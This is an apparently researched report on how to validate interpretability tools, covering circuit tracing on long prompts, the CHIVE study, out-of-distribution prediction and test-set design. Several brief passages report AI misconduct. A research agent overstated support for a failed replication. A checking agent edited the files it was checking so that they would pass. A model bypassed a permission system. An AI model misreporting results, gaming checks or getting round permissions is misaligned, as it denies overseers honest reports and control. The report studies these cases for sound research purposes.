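Circuit tracing has a more basic problem with long prompts, because the number of possible connections grows faster than the prompt's length. An attention head can move information to each token from that token and every earlier one, which gives $n(n+1)/2$ pairs for $n$ tokens. A prompt of 10 tokens has 55 pairs, one of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000, and one of 900,000 tokens has about 405 billion. A graph of everything that influenced an answer soon becomes too big to compute or read.

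Researchers usually respond by keeping prompts short. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs of a model's computation to judge whether generated code is correct, skips prompts longer than 550 characters, which is only a few lines of code. It also limits each graph to 8,192 feature nodes, where a node is one feature active at one token. This limit allows about 55 nodes per token for a 150-token prompt, but would allow less than one per token for a 10,000-token prompt. McDougall and colleagues illustrated their comparison of two kinds of tracing tools with the prompt "The National Data Authority (N".

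*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) instead traces failures on realistic benchmarks. The influences between tokens are too dense to make a usable graph, so the method removes weak connections. It can drop everything below a fixed threshold or keep a fixed share of the total influence in each layer. This choice matters more as prompts get longer. If an answer depends a little on each of 5,000 tokens, all these small influences may fall below the threshold, leaving only a few stronger connections that account for a small part of the answer. Keeping a fixed share avoids this, but the graph may again be too dense to read.

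Another option is to split the text into overlapping windows. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tried this on a simpler problem, scoring how much each input token contributed to an answer without tracing the steps in between. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, windows reduced the time per 1,000 examples from 1,230 to 690 seconds. A quality score, based on how much the prediction suffers when the researchers remove the highest-ranked tokens, fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54. But a window can't directly show links between tokens too far apart to fit in it, and those links are often the reason for studying a long prompt.

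Researchers can also change the model so that there is less to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave a model further training that made most of its attention connections exactly zero. Accounting for 90 percent of the influence on an answer took about 16 times fewer token pairs in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length, a 16-fold reduction offsets about a fourfold increase in length. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about very long prompts. A circuit found in the retrained model also may not exist in the original.

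Many tracing methods also hold attention patterns fixed, which, as McDougall and colleagues explain, makes the direct connections between features linear and therefore easy to calculate. The resulting graph can show what a head brought over from an earlier token, but not why the head attended to that token. In a sentence about Mary and John, the head has only a few tokens to choose from, but when a model finds one relevant clause in a contract of 100,000 tokens, the researcher probably most wants to know how it found the clause.

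## Tests on behaviours that were not chosen for the tool

Researchers who trace a model's computation choose which behaviours to study as well as which prompts to use. They often try a tool on many behaviours and write about the ones where it produced a clear explanation. This makes the tool look better than it is, much as reporting only the best of ten methods exaggerates how good that method is. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many attempts failed.

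### Attribution graphs and the prompts that worked

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at one token of its answer to one prompt. To build such graphs, Ameisen and colleagues train a large set of features to replace the model's MLPs. When they made this replacement in a small 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt they want to explain, the researchers add correction terms so that the replacement model's output matches the original's. They then calculate how strongly each active feature influences later ones and prune the graph, which typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes and 20 percent of the explained behaviour. Finally, they group related features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

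*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

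Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They add that the published examples are success cases and a biased sample. The figure is a rough estimate based on their own judgement of what counted as satisfying. They also chose the prompts, so the rate for ordinary user messages could be lower.

A single case study can still establish that a mechanism exists. The Sacramento experiment is good evidence that the model has a two-step route to the answer and that this route affects its output. The researchers also fixed the names and groups of features before running such experiments, so they couldn't adjust their interpretation to fit the results.

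Case studies can't show how common a mechanism is. Suppose a researcher traces 100 prompts, gets a readable graph for 25 of them, and finds two-step reasoning in 20 of those. That is 80 percent of the readable graphs, but the share among all 100 prompts could be anywhere from 20 to 95 percent. To narrow the range, she would have to assume that the other 75 prompts are similar. They may well differ, because computations with few steps are easier to read. Lindsey and colleagues had this problem with rhyming poems. In about half of the poems they examined, they found that features for the rhyme word were active before the model began the line. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or they may not have found the features that represented the plan.

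Case studies also make it hard to tell how much the tool contributed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, took four published cases in which another tool had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two Claude models trained before the cases came out, and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

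### CHIVE: looking for behaviours first

The main part of that paper, which came out of Anthropic in August 2026, is a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It collects behaviours without regard to whether any interpretability tool can explain them, in four steps:

1. It runs a model on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each.
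2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30 percent of the time. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question, which another model later uses to check whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. An agent looks for the cause. It edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes, usually for 10 to 15 different edits.
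4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and CHIVE discards the weaker investigations.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma got it wrong in 1 of 30. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference to the error rate, so the misleading names were the main cause.

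Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the rest. The false claims are plausible because the agent had selected those edits as worth testing. The researchers also removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, or results that didn't repeat. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

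### No gain over reading the transcript

A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then had to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the claim and the transcript of the conversation. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
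- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations at a given token in words.
- An SAE lists the most active features at a given token, with their verbal descriptions.

The table gives AUROC for the claims about Gemma, with three different models as the predicting agent.

| Predicting agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
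| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with the claims about Qwen3-8B either. A standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.012 for an AUROC of 0.81 on this many claims, and the error of a paired difference should be smaller, so the test would almost certainly have detected a gain of 0.05, though it could have missed one of 0.01.

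The agents did take the tools into account. Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16 percent of claims, mostly towards "this edit has no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. The tool made Opus more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because their output rarely describes causes. It usually mentions the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but both are already in the transcript. A language model checked the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of them.

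Some descriptions misled the agent. In one conversation, Gemma had to name a channel on the streaming site Twitch and chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one. The agent wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter, although it had leaned towards the right answer after reading only the transcript.

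The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and asked an agent to find it. This narrow training tends to leave the activations with a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an agent can succeed by looking for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a naturally occurring behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The earlier tests therefore happened to use behaviours that suited the tools.

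### What the result leaves open

CHIVE covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and ablation, because an agent that can intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. They didn't test attribution graphs either, which are designed to show the causal links that the other tools leave out. The result therefore doesn't contradict the findings of Lindsey and colleagues.

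Better agents might also benefit more from the tools. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and token positions, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. None of this improved the results, so a simple mistake in the setup is unlikely. But Gemini's results show that performance depends heavily on which agent reads the tools' output, and nobody tested human experts or agents trained to use these tools.

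A more serious concern is that the transcript may already reveal most of the answers, leaving the tools little to add. The evidence on this is mixed. On a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before it answers, the tools didn't help even on the 933 claims where the baseline agent was unsure. But Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of edits on itself, and on the full set of claims, before filtering, it did slightly better (by 0.015) than Opus did from the transcript alone, so Opus had missed some of what was predictable. A different model trained on the same data did just as well, so the improvement probably came from learning how Qwen3-8B tends to behave rather than from access to its internals.

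CHIVE's behaviours are also a selected sample. They are frequent, a language model flagged them as odd, and a simple edit to the prompt can switch them on or off. Many are coding mistakes or strange choices in short stories. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues contrast them with the behaviours in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports published with its new models. Researchers use the same tools in system cards to study, for instance, whether a model that bypassed a permission system believed this was legitimate. Such a belief may show up more clearly in the activations than the cause of a coding mistake.

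But as the post points out, the finding is reassuring only if the model would otherwise not have bypassed the system, and the tools didn't help with causal claims of that kind. The post recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence, and notes that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool with reading the transcript alone. Several of the researchers helped build the tools they tested, which makes the negative result more credible.

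### Internal signals that predicted behaviour on new inputs

Lee and colleagues, who gave the example of the neuron for "doctors" or "men", argue that researchers can act on an interpretation only if it predicts what happens under changed conditions. Two studies from 2025 report successful predictions of this kind.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt is correct. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks, including the one with Mary, John and the apple. For that task, they first located the part of the activations that encodes whether the right name is the first or second.

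In a method called counterfactual simulation, they copy this part of the activations from the model's run on a new prompt into its run on an old prompt, which has different names and which the model is known to answer correctly. If the model answered the new prompt with the first of its two names, it should now choose the first name in the old prompt. They repeat this with several old prompts. The more often the model chooses the name in the matching position, the more likely its answer to the new prompt is to be correct.

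They then changed the prompts in ten ways that made the model less accurate, and counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten. Here are four of the changes, with AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Task and change | Model's own confidence | Probe on the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an item within a price range? (different currency sign) | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
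| Indirect object (names from another language) | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts (different worked examples in the prompt) | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam (distracting text added) | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

On the price task with familiar prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. A test on familiar prompts alone would have made the probe look better, even though its score fell far more when the currency changed.

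Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predicted which rule a whole model would follow. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Every string in the training data was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore judge every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules disagree on strings that were absent from the training data, such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each parenthesis but isn't properly nested.

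All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, but they followed different rules on new ones. Li and colleagues used the familiar strings to look for attention heads that tracked the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened. Models with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. A similar pattern predicted which rule 79 other models followed when turning statements into questions.

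When the researchers ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, models with one type of tracking head got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but models with the other, more common type got better. Having the more common type was a good sign that a model had learned the rule, even though these heads interfered with the rule's use on new strings. The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, so testing only on those would have suggested the attention patterns hardly mattered.

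This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' view that only signals the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. But they predicted individual answers from one model, while Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of models to learn which patterns tend to accompany which rule. A researcher with a single commercial model can't make that comparison.

### Why some predictions succeeded

In both successful studies, the researchers knew the possible mechanisms in advance. Li and colleagues had built their data around two rules. Huang and colleagues used tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly worked out, and their methods' advantage shrank where less was known. The multiple-choice exam mixes subjects from law to algebra, so they could rely only on the shared question format, and they concluded that their methods did no better there than the model's own confidence.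 Both studies therefore used new inputs, but the behaviours suited the tool.

Both studies also checked how the internal signal relates to behaviour, either by transplanting activations or by comparing many models. CHIVE's agents had to guess that relationship from verbal descriptions.

Huang and colleagues also used different comparisons, testing their method against confidence scores and probes but not against a strong language model that reads the prompt and the answer. Such a reader would work out the right name in a sentence about Mary and John. Internal signals would be more useful on problems that no available reader can solve, but these tasks don't test that.

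A competition announced in 2026 comes closer to such a test. In Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, entrants receive an olympiad-level maths problem and a model that has solved it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the organisers change the problem, for instance by using different numbers. The 30 test problems are secret, and nobody knows the models' mechanisms beforehand.

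In early trials on one model, a probe was right 58 percent of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance, since the reported margins were 7.5 and 10 points. The final test will also be less precise than a test with 240 independent cases, because its 240 planned cases come from only 30 problems with eight models each. If the correlation between cases from the same problem is 0.2, the effective sample size is $240/(1 + 7 \times 0.2) = 100$.

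## A validation standard for circuit and feature tools

The number and kind of inputs a test needs depend on what the researchers claim. Showing that a mechanism exists somewhere in a model takes much less evidence than showing that a tool is 90 percent accurate on customers' messages. For some claims, a small test set is the best choice.

### What a few prompts can establish

One well-controlled case can show that a mechanism exists, as the Sacramento experiment did for two-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Testing another thousand cities would show how often the model reasons this way, which is a separate claim.

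A single case can also refute a claim about all inputs, no matter how many other cases fit the claim. The prompt about Stephen, Jacob and the necklace refuted such a claim about the indirect-object circuit. Researchers looking for a counterexample can choose the most awkward prompts they can think of, because the refutation doesn't depend on how they found it.

A small controlled set is often better than a large natural one for isolating a cause. In the CHIVE investigation of a random-number function, renaming two parameters cut Gemma's errors from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30. If the names made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. Thousands of natural programs with good and bad parameter names would also differ in length and difficulty, which would make it harder to tell whether the names caused the errors.

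A large effect can be detected with few test cases. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied model-written maths solutions that are correct except for one wrong plus or minus sign. They replayed solutions by Llama-3.3-70B up to a wrong minus sign in an integration problem and subtracted a single direction from the activations. The model switched to the correct sign in 13 of 14 held-out cases, while random directions had no such effect. The Wilson interval for 13 out of 14 is 69 to 99 percent, which is too wide to quote as a success rate but leaves little doubt that the direction affects the sign.

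A small test set can be enough to compare two methods. If one is 60 percent accurate and the other 90 percent, and they disagree on 40 percent of prompts, a test on 50 shared prompts will detect the difference about 97 percent of the time. A small set can also cover a narrow claim completely. If the claim is about 15 templates and the researcher tests all 15, the choice of templates adds no sampling error.

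Small sets also have definite limits. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues match kinds of evidence to the claims they support, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes refusal, they can say the change has this effect under the tested conditions. They can't yet say they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

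A few controlled prompts can't estimate performance on a population they don't represent, and they can't reliably rank methods that perform similarly. If two methods differ by five percentage points and disagree on 10 percent of prompts, a test on 50 shared prompts will detect the difference at most about one time in five.

### Seven steps for general claims

A claim about general performance, or about which of two similar methods is better, needs a different kind of test. One workable procedure is:

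1. Write down the claim, the target population and the score.
2. Split the data by template, source or document, never by prompt alone.
3. Cross domains with length bands, so that every domain appears at every length.
4. Set the sample size from the smallest difference that would matter.
5. Add matched negatives and a cheap baseline.
6. Freeze the tool and its settings before the final test.
7. Report every cell (one domain at one length) with an interval, and point out the worst one.

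Published papers recommend most of these steps separately. The combined procedure, the grid of domains and lengths, and the rules below for sizing and shrinking that grid are this report's own synthesis. Nobody has tested whether the whole procedure leads to better conclusions about interpretability tools.

A usable claim for the medical-advice detector would be that it catches at least 85 percent of requests for medical advice, in English or Spanish messages of up to 100,000 tokens, in each of five named kinds of text. Stating these limits also shows readers what the claim doesn't cover. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against extending a claim about a mechanism inside a model to the scientific subject the model was trained on. It recommends treating the mechanism as a hypothesis that needs independent testing.

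Splitting by source keeps everything made from one template or document, including paraphrases, translations and shortened versions, on the same side of the split. Otherwise the held-out score may show only that the tool can handle new names in familiar sentences.

Including texts of every length from every domain makes it possible to separate the effects of length and domain, which can't be done if all the short texts are trivia answers and all the long ones are essays. One way to do this is to cut four excerpts of different lengths from each document, all containing the same key passage, so that the length changes but the subject doesn't. The four excerpts still count as one source, so they must all stay on the same side of any data split.

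The sample size depends on the decision the test will inform. If a company would use a detector that catches 90 percent of requests but not one that catches 80, a margin of error of 10 points is too wide. A claim about a training method also requires testing several tools trained from different random seeds.

### Matched negatives and cheap baselines

*When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes "mechanistic unit tests" for circuits and features. A proposed mechanism should still work when the input is reworded in ways that don't matter, stop working on matched negatives, leave other behaviours undamaged, and outperform simple methods given the same budget. Researchers would plot the intended effect against the damage to other behaviours at several intervention strengths. In a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, measuring only the intended effect missed failures that involved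 particular words and negation.

The sign-error study shows why such tests matter. The intervention corrected 13 of 14 errors, but when Agarwal and colleagues applied it to correct solutions, it broke answers with a correct minus sign and left all 72 answers with a correct plus sign intact. The direction therefore controls whether the model writes a minus, and it fixes errors only where the minus is wrong.

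A matched negative resembles a positive example in everything except the property under test. For the medical-advice detector, it could be a message that mentions ibuprofen and a headache but only wants a translation. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) builds such examples for fallacy detectors. Some appeals to an expert are fallacious and others are sound, so a detector that flags all of them can look better than it is. The paper therefore generates new, sound arguments of the same type, with similar topic, length and register, and compares false alarms on these with false alarms on the benchmark's own valid arguments. According to the paper, the rate on generated examples depends on the prompt, model and filter used to produce them. Such a rate is useful for finding a weakness, but it doesn't predict how many false alarms will occur in real use.

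The usual control for an intervention is a random direction of the same length. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found that directions of equal length changed the model's state by different amounts. It recommends matching the control to the intervention where possible, then measuring and reporting any remaining differences.

A control also has to go through the entire analysis. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about false positives in AI-assisted science, measures the strength of a result $C$ as evidence for a claim $T$ by the ratio

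$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}$$

Suppose a tool picks the right answer from 100 options 90 percent of the time. If a control that lacks the relevant information succeeds 1 percent of the time, the ratio of the two success rates is 90. If clues in the wrong options let the control succeed 15 percent of the time, the ratio is 6. Trying many settings and keeping the best also raises the success rate possible without the relevant information, so the control has to include the same search. Pruning could find an accurate circuit even for a nonsense task, and a control that only shuffled the prompts for a finished circuit would have missed this.

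### Freezing the tool before the final test

Freezing covers everything the researcher could still adjust: the components in a circuit, the ablation method, the alarm threshold, the instructions to a grading model and the pass mark. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical pass marks because they prevent researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one that the data happen to support.

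Agarwal and colleagues offer a good model for this step. They had 3,253 solutions from five open models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. They used 1,000 of these to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks, and recorded those choices in version control before scoring the other 2,253. Of their 29 planned checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six failures.

They also reported results for all ten combinations of model and task. In all five models, most of the wrong signs were decided in late layers, but the share of errors that the intervention could flip ranged from 4 to 93 percent. Phi-4 had the lowest rates, even though 97 percent of its clear determinant errors were decided late, the highest share of the five models. Researchers who tested only Llama might have concluded that finding where a model writes a sign is enough to change it.

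The held-out problems came from the same generators as the first batch. The determinants, for instance, all used whole numbers from −5 to 5. The freeze protects against tuning to particular problems, but the results don't show how the method would do on other kinds of maths.

### A grid of 2,000 items

Suppose the medical-advice detector has to work on customer chats, coding questions, contracts, news articles and fiction. The researcher uses four length bands, with upper limits of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Five domains and four bands make 20 cells, so 100 independent items per cell makes 2,000 in total.

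The margin of error is widest when the true accuracy is 50 percent. For one cell it is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.098$$

or about 10 points in either direction. With 20 such intervals, we should expect about one to miss its true value. To be 95 percent confident that all 20 hold together, the researcher can divide the 5 percent error among them. Each interval then gets 0.25 percent, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and the margin grows to about 15 points.

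| What the researcher estimates | Items | Margin at worst |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| One cell, with all 20 intervals holding together | 100 | ±15.1 points |
| One domain over all lengths | 400 | ±4.9 points |
| One length band over all domains | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| The whole grid | 2,000 | ±2.2 points |

High scores have narrower intervals. For 90 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval is 83 to 94 percent, or 77 to 96 percent with the larger multiplier. Both intervals extend below 85 percent, so a cell with that score can't support a claim of at least 85 percent.

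The design is better at comparing methods. If two methods run on the same items and disagree on 10 percent of them, the full grid has an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Within one cell, the difference would have to be about 9 points for the same chance of detection.

These figures require 100 separate sources in every cell. If a cell contained ten variants of each of ten templates, with a correlation of 0.2 between variants of the same template, it would carry as much information as 36 independent items, and its margin would be 16 points. Five hundred documents are enough to give every cell 100 separate sources if each document supplies four excerpts. The margins for single cells and length bands then stay the same, but those for domains and the whole grid widen.

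The lowest score tends to understate the detector's accuracy in that cell, because selecting the minimum favors cells that scored low by chance (the winner's curse in reverse). If the detector were exactly 90 percent accurate in every cell, the lowest of the 20 observed scores would still average about 84 percent. The researcher should test the worst cell again on new items before concluding that it is a real weakness.

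Average accuracy also depends on how the length bands are weighted, and it can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose accuracy in the four bands, from shortest to longest, is 95, 93, 85 and 60 percent. The plain average is 83 percent. If the bands contain 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent of the company's messages, the accuracy customers experience is 93 percent. Both averages are correct, but a reader can't tell from either that the detector is wrong on two out of five very long messages.

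A circuit could be scored on each item by whether it gives the same answer as the full model, with the full model's accuracy shown next to the result in each cell.

### What to drop on a smaller budget

Extra variants from the same template are the first thing to drop because they add little information. If the budget still allows only 800 independent items, there are several ways to allocate them.

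| Plan for 800 items | Items per cell | Margin for one cell | Margin if all intervals hold together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 domains, 4 length bands | 40 | ±15.5 points | ±23.9 points |
| 5 domains, shortest and longest bands only | 80 | ±11.0 points | ±15.7 points |
| 2 domains, 4 length bands | 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.7 points |

The last plan has the narrowest margins, but it tests only two of the five domains. The middle plan is usually best for a general claim. It assumes that performance changes in one direction as texts get longer, in which case the middle bands would mostly show where a decline begins. The sparse autoencoders that broke down after 128 tokens would have failed clearly in the longest band. If even 80 items per cell are too many, the researcher can give up separate intervals for each cell and report results only by domain and by length. Researchers should cut domains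 last and limit the claim to the domains they tested.

The order changes if computing time, rather than labels, is the limit. With typical lengths of 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, the longest band accounts for 90 percent of the tokens the model must process. Halving the items in that band cuts the total by 45 percent and widens the margin of error for each of its cells from about 10 to 14 points.

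Testing often takes much less computation than building the tool. Scoring a circuit on 2,000 items takes about 6,000 runs, because each item goes through the full model, the circuit and the ablated model. Finding the circuit with exact edge scores takes millions of runs. Human labels can cost much more than computing, although importance sampling reduces the number needed for rare concepts. A lab that can't afford the grid can make a narrower claim and test it properly.

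### MIB and hidden test data

Mueller and colleagues already follow several of these steps in MIB. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. MIB includes random circuits as a baseline and divides the indirect-object templates into separate groups. Researchers upload their circuits to a public leaderboard to get a score on the private test data. The private indirect-object prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

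The private set has 1,000 indirect-object prompts but only 50 colour questions. If each question were scored right or wrong, 50 questions would leave a margin of error of up to 14 points. The prompts are also short, so a good result doesn't show that a method works on long inputs. MIB also includes only combinations of model and task where the model is at least 75 percent accurate, which makes the behaviour easier to define but excludes cases where the model often fails.

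*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB and drew ten methods from four teams. One of its scores measures how far the behaviour of a method's circuits is from the full model's, averaged over nine circuit sizes, where 0 is best. On the indirect-object task, one new method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 Small, tied for the best result, but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, where random circuits scored 0.72. It would have looked excellent if tested only on GPT-2 Small. Eight methods scored either 0.02 or 0.03 on GPT-2 Small, and the results table gives no intervals, so their order is not informative.

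Hidden test data protect against direct tuning, but teams can still tune their methods using the score each submission returns. A team that submits 20 versions and reports the best one has used the hidden data to choose its settings. Organisers could limit submissions and write new templates for each round, then publish the old ones.

The model under study, or an AI system helping with the research, may also have read about a public task during training. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that tried to replicate the indirect-object work. Its circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, yet the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion.

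### Checklists and disclosure rules

Barez and colleagues propose the broadest framework, which evaluates explanations on five dimensions: whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, whether it is stable, whether its parts are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use it. Researchers would first define the scope, then choose baselines, vary seeds and settings, and report all five dimensions along with failures. The framework specifies no sample sizes and no rule for splitting data. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating everything could require too many resources for large studies and that the thresholds may be arbitrary. For stability, for example, Méloux and colleagues only tentatively suggest a cutoff of 0.8 for overlap between circuits.

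One of its measures addresses the problem of averages. It is the share of prompts $x$ on which intervening on the components $S$ has an effect $s$ of at least some minimum size $\tau$:

$$\text{Coverage} = \Pr\big(|s(S,x)| \geq \tau\big)$$

Because this measure uses an absolute value, a steering vector that pushes two thirds of prompts the right way and one third the wrong way could have a coverage of 100 percent. Researchers who report coverage should count the two directions separately.

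Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that a paper's abstract state whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text would list the assumptions, give a test or possible counterexample for each, and explain what changes if one fails. For the indirect-object circuit, one assumption, which a high faithfulness score can't confirm, is that swapping activations doesn't switch on a parallel route that the model doesn't normally use.

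Lin and Liu looked for a dedicated section on such assumptions in ten papers and found none. Five of the ten used a score such as faithfulness as causal evidence without separately stating the assumptions behind it. Their larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but this adds little evidence because its coders read only abstracts and basic publication details. Lin and Liu also discuss the worry that disclosure could become boilerplate. Even a careful list of assumptions doesn't test the tool on new inputs, so disclosure helps with the first step of the protocol but can't replace the others.

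### Running the code

Researchers may not follow a written protocol. Bai and colleagues built an AI agent that reads a study's report, runs its code and tests the findings on new data or models. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten replications and ten open-ended projects by AI agents, and ten repositories written by people.

In one replication, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the model's. The original code had computed it on only the first 20 examples, a convenience set that the report didn't mention. The human reviewer had reported no problem. The checking agent used the full dataset and, in this case, got a better score of 0.72.

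The agent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had identified, plus 51 that they had missed. Two other versions, one that read only the report and one that could also read the code but not run it, agreed with the reviewers far less. More than 90 percent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Missing packages and broken files counted as failures, even if they occurred in only one of three runs, so this figure isn't the share of projects with wrong results.

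Human reviewers needed 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agent usually took under 30 minutes for AI-generated work and about an hour for human-written repositories. However, the three reviewers also wrote the paper, only one reviewer assessed each project, and in early runs the agent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass. The agent is better suited to catching undisclosed shortcuts than to approving a study. The evaluation of *Mechanist* (2026), an AI system for running interpretability experiments, included related checks, such as whether training and test data stayed separate and whether the data was broad enough to support the claim.

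### Validation without ground truth

None of these steps shows whether a circuit is the mechanism the model uses. Researchers can check that only in models whose mechanism is already known, and tests by Shi and colleagues suggest that good results in those models may not carry over to ordinary trained models.

Results from MIB suggest that tests with a known answer can favour different methods from tests without one. One test used a model trained to contain a known circuit, where higher scores are better and random circuits score 0.44. A fast method that replaces ablated signals with averages scored 0.78, and a refined version that takes the replacements from matched prompts scored 0.71. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the refined version's circuits were much closer to the model's behaviour, with a distance of 0.03 compared with 0.29 for the averaging version. The gap on the known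 circuit is small and could be due to chance, but the refined version's large advantage on GPT-2 Small did not appear there. Labs should therefore look at both kinds of result when choosing a method.

Matched negatives and predictions on new inputs don't require a known mechanism, so researchers can use them on any model. These checks can rule out wrong explanations, but several explanations may survive them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines under which a claim would count as confirmed only after it also passed its tests on unfamiliar kinds of input. Where a check is technically impossible, reviewers would estimate how uncertain the claim remains. Work that doesn't meet the minimum would carry the label "largely uncertain".
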